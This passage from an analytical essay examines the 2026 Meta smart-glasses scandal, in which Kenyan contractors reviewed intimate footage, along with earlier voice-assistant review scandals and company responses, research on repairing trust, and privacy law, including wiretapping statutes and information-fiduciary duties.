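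In late February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, working with the Kenyan-based journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, reported that workers in Nairobi were labelling images and video from Meta's smart glasses to train Meta's models. The workers, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, also checked transcripts to see whether the glasses' assistant had answered correctly. Several told the journalists that they had seen people undressing, using the toilet, having sex and watching pornography, as well as bank cards. In one case a pair of glasses left on a bedside table had filmed the owner's partner. One worker said that the people in some clips could not have known they were being recorded, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

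Meta replied that it "sometimes" used contractors to review what people shared with its AI, "as stated in our privacy policy", and that it filtered the data first to protect people's privacy. Former Meta employees confirmed to the Swedish journalists that software automatically blurred faces before anyone labelled the footage. The workers said the blurring sometimes failed, and a former employee agreed that it did, especially in poor light. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* states that nobody had anonymised the footage. The more detailed accounts suggest that Meta tried to, but that its software missed some faces.

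Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, doubted that a close reading of Meta's policy would turn up a false statement. He called the legal liability unclear but was sure there was a "PR liability". Meta may have kept its word in the sense of following its written terms. But Clark's argument about business obligations implies that a company also owes something to people who bought its product because of its advertising, and in that case a clause that few buyers read does not settle whether Meta acted with integrity.

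Owners of the glasses learned about the reviewers because workers talked to journalists, as speaker owners had learned about theirs in 2019. No owner could have found out by inspecting the device, so d, the chance of discovery, depended on whether a few people in insecure jobs were willing to talk. According to The Decoder, Sama's workers had signed extensive non-disclosure agreements, the company banned phones from the offices, and workers believed they could lose their jobs for asking questions.

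### The end of the contract, the lawsuits and the senators' letter

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the report. On 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) attributes that figure to Sama. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, but did not specify which ones. Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was punishing the workers for speaking out, and said the standards in question were "standards of secrecy".

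The evidence doesn't settle Meta's motive. The timing fits retaliation, but Meta may instead have wanted to distance itself from a contractor at the centre of a scandal, or have looked into the contractor's work because of the reports and disliked what it found. Whatever the motive, workers at other contractors could easily conclude that talking to a journalist may lead to a thousand colleagues losing their jobs. If that keeps them quiet, d falls, and a vendor's fear for its reputation protects customers less.

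Ending the contract changed who did the reviewing but did not end human review. In October, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, were still able to cite Meta's own disclosures that it might keep images from the glasses and use them to train AI with the help of human reviewers.

Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a proposed class action against Meta and Luxottica of America on 4 March, arguing that the companies failed to disclose that videos from Meta AI glasses went to a subcontractor in Kenya. On 31 August their lawyers filed an amended complaint that added bystanders, people who had never bought or worn the glasses. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) quotes its main argument that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*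 reports that the expanded suit includes dozens of consumers, and *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) mentions more than 70 people suing over intimate images. A Meta spokesperson told Hong that the company disagreed with the allegations and would fight them.

Meta's defence is weakest against the bystanders' claim. Owners at least had the chance to read the terms, but bystanders and the partner in the bedroom did not.

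Wyden and Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at the end of October to ask whether Meta had tested the glasses for their potential to enable voyeurism, which images it used for training, and whether people could have their data deleted. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 25 November. The letter distinguished human review that the person in the picture had knowingly requested from exposing "unsuspecting individuals' intimate moments" to strangers for AI training. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) calls this an inquiry, but the letter is not a finding, and Meta did not have to answer it as it would a subpoena.

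The claims in this episode have very different standing.

| Claim | Who makes it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors review some of what people share with Meta AI | Meta, in its terms and its reply to the press | Meta accepts it |
| Reviewers saw nudity, sex and bank cards | Several Sama workers, speaking to the Swedish newspapers | Consistent accounts from people who did the work; Meta replied that it filters the data first |
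| Blurring sometimes misses faces | Sama workers and a former Meta employee | Accounts from both ends of the process agree |
| Meta's marketing misled buyers | The plaintiffs | Meta disputes it, and the court has to decide |
| Meta dropped Sama because workers spoke out | Wambalo | Meta gives another reason, and Sama says it knew of no failure |

By autumn, people gave Meta little benefit of the doubt. In October, some owners said on online forums that their glasses had started recording conversations without their consent after a software update. Meta said it had fixed the problem but did not explain it. People who had read about Kenya that year had reason to suspect something worse than an ordinary faulty update. Slovic described this pattern, in which distrust reinforces itself.

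### Whether people stopped buying the glasses

Meta sold seven million pairs in 2025, more than triple the previous year's total. The investigation appeared two months into 2026, so figures for the first half of the year cover its immediate aftermath. *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026) gives the research firm Counterpoint's headline estimate, and *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) adds more of Counterpoint's data. Omdia, a rival firm, gives its own estimate in *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026). EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026), the French version of its results, covers the third quarter.

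| Source | Period in 2026 | Change | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, for Counterpoint | January to June | Up 263% on a year earlier | All AI glasses shipped |
| Horne, using Counterpoint's data | January to June | Up 22% on the previous six months | AI glasses without a display, 94% of them Meta's |
| Omdia | January to June | Up 127% on a year earlier, to 4.2 million | All AI glasses shipped |
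| EssilorLuxottica | July to September | Up 20% on a year earlier | Revenue from AI glasses and Nuance Audio hearing devices |

Buyers did not desert Meta in the spring. The 22% rise is more telling than the yearly figures because it is measured against six months that included Christmas. But the estimates are hard to reconcile. Omdia's numbers imply that all companies together shipped about 1.9 million pairs in the first half of 2025, so if Meta sold seven million that year, it must have sold more than five million in the second half. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) gives Omdia's estimate of Meta's shipments in the first half of 2026 as 3.4 million. That would be a drop of about a third from the previous six months, whereas Counterpoint reports a rise. The firms may define AI glasses differently, and pairs shipped to shops in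 one period may sell in another. The estimates disagree too much to reveal a modest effect of the scandal in either direction.

Growth had clearly slowed by the third quarter. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables rose from €402 million to €486 million, and sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses had slowed from earlier in the year, according to the Reuters story on KSL. Distrust of Meta is one possible reason among several. High sales a year earlier made fast growth harder. Meta announced a new generation in September, and some customers may have waited for it. Meta had also started selling glasses without the Ray-Ban name, and EssilorLuxottica's figures may not include all of those. EssilorLuxottica's shares rose 14% the day after it published the results, so investors had been expecting worse.

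The timing also suggests that the Kenyan reviewers were not the main cause. If they had put buyers off, sales should have suffered most in the spring, when the story was new. During the summer, the public argument was more about the people wearing the glasses. Videos of men secretly filming and harassing women had spread, and the nickname "pervert glasses" had caught on. *Meta glasses face more challenges* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in August that sales were strong even though misuse had led to bans and to apps that warn people when camera glasses are nearby.

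Wearing Meta's smart glasses had become embarrassing, which is a different problem from distrusting the company. A correspondent for The Economist lost the charging case for a pair of Ray-Ban Metas and kept wearing them as ordinary sunglasses. At an outdoor performance of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, a parent of one of the young actors accused the correspondent of secretly filming. In *How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against ‘pervert glasses’* (2026), the correspondent reports feeling creepy in them ever since, even with the electronics dead. Bell (2026), in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, reports that other owners had also changed their habits. Shipments are a poor measure of this reaction because they include glasses that people have stopped wearing. Figures for how often people use the glasses would be better, and Meta has them.

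Meta's choices suggest that it saw the same problem. In July the head of Instagram said that the service would ban people who posted videos of themselves harassing others with the glasses. In August Meta stopped the glasses from recording when the wearer covers the light. It then introduced glasses without a camera. These measures protect bystanders from wearers, or reassure them, but owners can't learn from them who watches the footage that the glasses send to Meta.

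### Whether distrust spread to rivals

In 2019 suspicion spread from one company to the next because rivals were also having people listen to users' recordings. Journalists who had read about Alexa looked for people who listened to Google Assistant and Siri, and by August reporters had found contractors listening to some Skype calls for Microsoft and to users' voice chats for Facebook. The spread of distrust was justified in that case, since a customer who had switched from Alexa to Siri in May to avoid human review would not have avoided it.

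The glasses are a less clear test because Meta had so much of the market that rivals had little business to lose. Shipments of augmented-reality glasses, which show images in front of the wearer's eyes, rose by 449% in the first half of 2026, but from a very low base. In *Negative sentiment threatens AI glasses push*, Hutchinson (2026) warned in July that the backlash could derail Snapchat's plans for glasses as well as Meta's, but had no sales figures to support this forecast.

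Martin, Borah and Palmatier's results suggest that a rival gains from a scandal bad enough to make customers switch, but loses if people merely conclude that the whole industry is careless. With smart glasses, bystanders cannot easily tell one maker's camera from another's, or know whether the footage goes to contractors. A pub's ban on smart glasses applies to every brand, as would the temporary ban that Norway's government proposed in October for places such as parks, beaches and schools. Customers of a rival with better privacy practices would therefore face much of the hostility directed at Meta's customers, even if they trusted the rival more. Google plans to launch its own AI glasses by the end of 2026, and its first buyers will wear them among people who have learned from Meta's glasses to look for a camera.

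## How trust is repaired, and what the law adds

After a scandal, a vendor can apologise, deny the story, change its practices, or say nothing and wait. Experiments suggest that what the vendor should say depends on whether people blame the failure on incompetence or dishonesty.

### Why an apology can backfire

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, start from the idea that people judge a mistake and a lie differently. People assume that a skilled worker sometimes performs badly but that an unskilled one cannot perform well, so one failure is weak evidence of incompetence. They also assume that a dishonest person will often behave well, for instance when someone is watching, but that an honest person will never cheat, so a single act of cheating seems to prove dishonesty.

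People who apologize admit guilt and promise to behave better. Admitting a mistake does little harm and the promise has some value, but admitting dishonesty does great harm and few people believe the promise. Kim and colleagues therefore predicted that apologies would work better for failures of competence and denials for failures of integrity.

They tested this on 200 business students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of a job interview. The recruiter in the video mentioned a report that the applicant had filed a tax return understating a client's income. Half the students heard that the applicant had not known the tax rules well enough, and half heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

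When the applicant was accused of deliberate misreporting, students thought her more honest and were more inclined to hire her if she denied it than if she apologized. When she was accused of ignorance, an apology generally worked better. Students' ratings of her competence and their answers to general questions about taking a risk on her did not follow this pattern.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The main pattern held. Overall, students trusted her less when the ruling contradicted what she had said. But an applicant who had falsely denied deliberate misconduct did almost as well on most measures as one who had confessed to it. Kim and colleagues thought this was irrational and urged managers to give liars less credit.

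Both answers left the applicant's ratings higher than they had been just after the accusation, but generally lower than before it. The students were also judging a stranger, whereas a vendor's customers may have years of experience with it. Saying nothing does not solve the problem either, because, as Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argue in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, declining to comment neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement.

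### When a company is at fault

A company's denial can work even against good evidence. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, gave 282 students in Sweden news stories about an invented energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. In one version, hidden-camera footage showed an official taking the money. Students still thought better of the company's integrity and benevolence when it denied the bribery than when it apologised. They were equally willing to trust the company after either response. The study measured reactions within minutes, so it does not show what happens once the facts are beyond dispute.

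Other results are more favorable to apologies. In an experiment with 368 people, *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* found that apologizing for an ethical failure helped because people found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame. But the apology also had a drawback, presumably because it left no doubt about who was responsible.

Privacy failures can involve incompetence or dishonesty, and people react differently to the two. Bansal, Hansen and Chen (2012), in *Not All Privacy Losses Cost the Same*, compared a website that hackers had broken into with one that had deliberately passed users' data to other companies. Both exposed the same number of accounts, but trust fell further after the deliberate sharing. Vendors therefore have a motive to present a choice as a mistake. *Repairing Integrity-Based Trust Violations in Ascription Disputes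 for Potential E-Commerce Customers* describes online sellers who blame incompetence when customers accuse them of lacking integrity. The voice assistant scandals of 2019 involved both kinds of failure, since the speakers activated by accident but the companies chose to have people listen to the recordings.

Users can regain confidence in a device's abilities by trying it out. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) collected 199 failures and found that people returned to simple requests, such as playing a song, before using the assistant fully again. Accidental activations damaged trust less than failures in which the assistant captured more speech than the user intended. Trying the device does not show owners whether a vendor has deleted a recording.

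### How Apple, Microsoft and Amazon responded

Apple announced its changes to Siri in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), about a month after reports that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. Microsoft ran into trouble with Recall, a Windows feature that takes searchable screenshots every few seconds. Recall captures a screen instead of a room, but like an ambient device it collects whatever is there. Amazon faced the same criticism as Apple in 2019 but changed the least of the three companies.

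| Step | Apple, Siri | Microsoft, Recall | Amazon, Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reaction | Suspended human review | Made the feature opt-in, then held it back from the launch of new PCs | Defended human review and continued it |
| New default | Keeps no audio unless the owner opts in | Off until the owner turns it on | No change; customers who object must opt out |
| Access to the data | Only Apple's employees, not contractors, may listen | Encrypted; the owner must confirm their identity to open it | Reviewers still listen to recordings of customers who have not opted out |
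| What remained | Computer-generated transcripts | Frequent screenshots, for those who opt in | Human review |

Kim and colleagues' results weigh against Apple's decision to apologise, because many customers would have called what it did dishonest. But Apple could hardly have denied the reviews, which it had already confirmed. Its wording also limited the damage, since "we haven't been fully living up to our high ideals" implies that Apple still held those ideals. The changes it made mattered more than the wording. *Effect of penitence on social media trust and privacy concerns*, a survey of Facebook users, found that a persuasive apology influenced trust through people's sense that the company's later actions matched its words.

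Apple's new rules still had gaps. It continued to keep transcripts of requests, and Comparitech's *A complete guide to smart speaker privacy* notes that people who opt in cannot delete recordings that reviewers have already heard or that are more than six months old. Apple no longer links these recordings to the device's random identifier, which protects owners' identities but also prevents them from withdrawing the recordings.

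Siri's use grew after the apology. At its developer conferences, Apple said that Siri handled 25 billion requests a month in 2020, or about 0.8 billion a day, and 1.5 billion a day in 2024. But the number of Apple devices also grew, and requests such as asking for the weather require little trust. The share of owners who agreed to let employees listen would be a better measure of trust, but Apple has not promoted that figure.

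Microsoft's problem with Recall at first looked like a failure of ability. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, the feature nearly launched in 2024 with its database unencrypted, so any app on the computer could extract it. Microsoft encrypted the screenshots, added filters for passwords and card numbers, let owners remove the feature, and released the redesigned version in April 2025. A year later, a researcher who had broken into the first version extracted data from the new one using only an ordinary Windows login. Microsoft replied that the feature was working as designed and that its security had not been bypassed.

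The redesign improved encryption but did not satisfy people who objected to the constant screenshots. The messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its chats in May 2025. By October 2026 Microsoft was testing another tool, which Simões (2026) says abandons the monitoring model, in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada*. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* calls the tool Context Vault and quotes someone who had "never in my life wanted a tool like Recall". Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run Recall, so even accurate figures on its use would be weak evidence of whether the public forgives Microsoft.

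Amazon kept most of its practices. Judging by its speaker sales, it also kept its customers, but their staying is weak evidence that they trust the company. Researchers at the University of Oxford interviewed Alexa users, most of whom had received the device as a gift or a giveaway, and found "a fundamental lack of trust in Amazon among the participants". A minority unplugged or deactivated the assistant when they were not using it, and the others found ways to live with their worries.

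### Whether people who stay have forgiven

The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 revealed that a quiz app had harvested the profiles of up to 87 million Facebook users, many of whom had never used the app. Facebook set up a page where people could check whether they were affected. Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026), in *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, surveyed 380 users before and after these notifications. Those who learned that they were victims lost more trust than the others and became less inclined to keep using Facebook, but the differences were small. Six months later, among the 183 people who answered again, the differences had disappeared.

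This does not prove that the victims' trust recovered, because the study compared them with other Facebook users, who had also read about the scandal and may have lost trust as well. A follow-up experiment with 653 people suggested another reason for caution. When leaving a network was too difficult, victims tended to think better of it, apparently to reconcile their opinion with staying. An Alexa owner with a house full of compatible lamps could come to trust Amazon in the same way, even if Amazon had done nothing to deserve it.

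### What enforcement can change

A legal penalty, F, adds to what a vendor stands to lose by breaking a promise. With S, d and R as before (the saving from cheating, the chance of discovery and the lost profit), it pays to keep the promise if

S < d × (R + F)

The invented start-up has $50 million to lose and a 5% chance of being discovered, so a $25 million fine raises its expected loss only from $2.5 million to $3.75 million, below the $10 million it could save by cheating. The fine would have to exceed $150 million for the expected loss to outweigh the saving. Raising the chance of discovery to 25% would have the same effect without a fine, since the expected loss would be $12.5 million. Inspections and protection for whistleblowers may therefore deter cheating better than large fines that companies rarely have to pay.

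In May 2023, the FTC announced cases against Alexa and Ring, Amazon's home camera company, on the same day. In the Alexa case, it alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and, when parents asked for deletion, had failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. Owners could not have discovered any such transcripts by using their speakers. Amazon disputed the claims but agreed to pay $25 million, about 26 minutes of its sales. The order also barred Amazon from improving its products with recordings that customers had asked it to delete, which was more useful than the payment.

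The FTC alleged that Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and that one employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds, restrict human review and report unauthorised access to the FTC. It also had to delete the models and algorithms built from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. In the inequality, deletion reduces S because the company cannot keep what it gained, and compulsory reporting raises d.

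Private lawsuits have led to settlements but set little legal precedent. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, about nine hours of its profit, to settle claims that Siri had recorded people by accident and that outsiders had heard the recordings. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Because they settled, no court decided whether the recordings were illegal.

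Data protection law in the European Union goes further, because it requires a company to have a lawful reason for processing personal data even if it has made no promises about that data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires companies to collect no more than they need for a stated purpose, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. When recordings leaked in 2019, Google at first publicly defended human review and said it would investigate the reviewer responsible, Search Engine Land reported. Weeks later, Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings to stop the reviews, and Google agreed to keep them paused across the EU for at least three months. Google said it had already paused them, so the regulator may just have made a voluntary pause harder to reverse.

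The GDPR also protects bystanders, because it covers anyone whose data a company handles. Individuals are exempt when they process data for purely personal purposes, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath. The same reasoning could apply to someone who wears camera glasses in the street.

American enforcement works best when a vendor has broken a promise or a specific rule, such as one on children's data. It helps less when a vendor announces a worse practice in advance. Two years after the Alexa order, for example, Amazon was still able to withdraw the setting that had kept some owners' recordings off its servers.

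### Whether listening without recording is interception

Siri Recap listens on purpose, unlike a speaker that wakes by mistake, and according to Apple it never saves the sound. Сизов reports that some lawyers doubt this is enough, because many American wiretapping laws depend on whether someone acquired the contents of a private conversation. Federal law defines interception as the "aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication using a device, and those contents include its meaning. Read literally, this definition could cover a summary. New Hampshire's law is similar, and Daniel Pi, who teaches law at the state's university, thinks it is broad enough to cover the watch's listening features.

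Massachusetts defines an intercepting device as one that can transmit, receive, amplify or record speech. Colin Zick thinks this could include a watch that takes in conversation continuously and writes a summary. The state exempts hearing aids, but a watch that gives ordinary users a written account of a conversation would probably not qualify. The law also applies to secret listening, so wearers who told everyone present would probably comply. Apple's decision to give no signal while Siri Recap is listening therefore affects the wearer's legal position as well as other people's comfort.

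Apple's best argument is that such laws were aimed at people who listen in, and that nobody at Apple hears the sound or reads the text. Courts have not settled whether software that extracts meaning and discards the sound has acquired the contents of a conversation.

Federal law generally allows recording if one participant agrees, so it would not normally stop a wearer from summarising their own dinner conversation. About a dozen states require everyone's agreement. Even under the federal rule, a wearer cannot consent to the recording of a conversation between other people, such as those that Cox's watch summarised in a café. But the law protects speech only when the speakers have a reasonable expectation of privacy, and people chatting across a counter may not have one. The therapy session in Cox's home is a much stronger case for protection, since it was private and Cox was not taking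 part.

Pi thinks legal responsibility may fall on wearers, because they chose to turn the feature on. A wearer in New Hampshire could in theory face a civil claim or prosecution, but Pi would be surprised if prosecutors pursued a case in which nobody suffered harm. Proving that the feature was on would often be difficult.

A vendor's ability to use the data may affect its liability. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about AI software that listened to customer service calls, a federal judge in California let the claims proceed in February 2025, reasoning that Google was able to use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did. If other courts adopt this test, a design that makes conversations unreadable to the vendor, backed by attestation, would be a legal defence as well as a selling point. Bystanders' claims over Meta's glasses may clarify the law further. *Meta Smart Glasses Suit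 Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, an article by lawyers in Law360, argues that the suit raises the question of whether privacy laws and product disclosures adequately address the risks to people who do not use the devices.

### A duty of loyalty

A company that keeps its promises and secures its servers may still use its customers' data against them. Some legal scholars therefore want companies that hold personal data to owe fiduciary duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who must put the interests of the people who rely on them first. A lawyer, for example, cannot sell a client's secrets even if a clause in the contract allows it.

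In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that people depend on online companies much as patients depend on doctors. The companies know a great deal about their users and invite their trust, while users know little about the companies and cannot check what they do. Balkin proposed that the companies owe their users duties, though narrower ones than a doctor's. A company could still make money from its users' data, but not by using it to manipulate or betray them.

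In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed requiring companies to act in the best interests of the people who expose their data to them. The duty would cover product design as well as data handling, and companies could not escape it by changing their terms. It would be a legal substitute for benevolence, the ground of trust that customers find hardest to judge. In the Echo case, a court could ask whether sending every recording to the cloud served owners or only Amazon, and Amazon would have to prove its claim that its new assistant needed the cloud.

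In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC when it brought the Alexa and Ring cases, and David Pozen objected to giving technology companies a legal duty of loyalty to their users. They argued that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interest in collecting more data often conflicts with users' interest in giving up less. Doctors can earn a living without betraying patients, but a company funded by targeted advertising earns more by watching users closely and keeping them online. In their view, the new duty would either forbid this business, which lawmakers should do explicitly, or leave it intact and make it look respectable. They also worried that the idea would draw attention away from breaking up dominant companies or restricting their business models.

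Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors' duties to shareholders do not entitle them to break the law. A factory's owners may want to save money by polluting a river, but its directors must still obey environmental law. This answers the charge that directors would face contradictory legal duties, but a company would still profit from doing as little as the courts allowed. The force of Khan and Pozen's second objection depends on how the vendor makes money. A company that earns its money from selling pendants and subscriptions could serve its users loyally without abandoning its business. That would be harder for a vendor that uses what people say for advertising, as Comparitech reports Amazon does with Alexa unless the customer opts out.

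The comparison with doctors does not fit bystanders well. A patient chooses the doctor, and the doctor owes loyalty to the patient, even when the patient talks about relatives. A vendor loyal only to the wearer might give the wearer a full account of what everyone else said. To protect bystanders, lawmakers would have to extend the duty of loyalty to them or limit what the device may collect.

### Whether legal protection makes people more willing

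Kim and colleagues cite a theory that people can trust strangers partly because they believe that laws and regulations will protect them. If so, stronger privacy law should make people more willing to use ambient devices. Bauer, Gerdon and colleagues tested part of this claim in *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?* (2022). They surveyed the same people in Germany more than once around the time the GDPR took effect, and ran an experiment in which some participants received information about the law. Neither the survey nor the experiment showed that the law had increased trust.

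That study asked about data collectors in general, not about buying a speaker or a watch, and the law was too new for people to have seen much enforcement. In Cvetkovic and colleagues' survey, people in Ireland, where the GDPR applies, trusted AI companies less than people in the United States did. But the countries differ in many other ways, and stronger laws may make people more aware of what can go wrong.

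People may respond more to protection they can see working, such as the local board's power to close the plant in Slovic's study. The closest evidence about devices is the strong demand for guaranteed security updates in Morgner and colleagues' experiment. Their proposed label gave buyers a right to compensation for late fixes. The experiment did not test a guarantee without that right, so it does not show how much of the extra demand came from the updates and how much from being able to enforce the guarantee.
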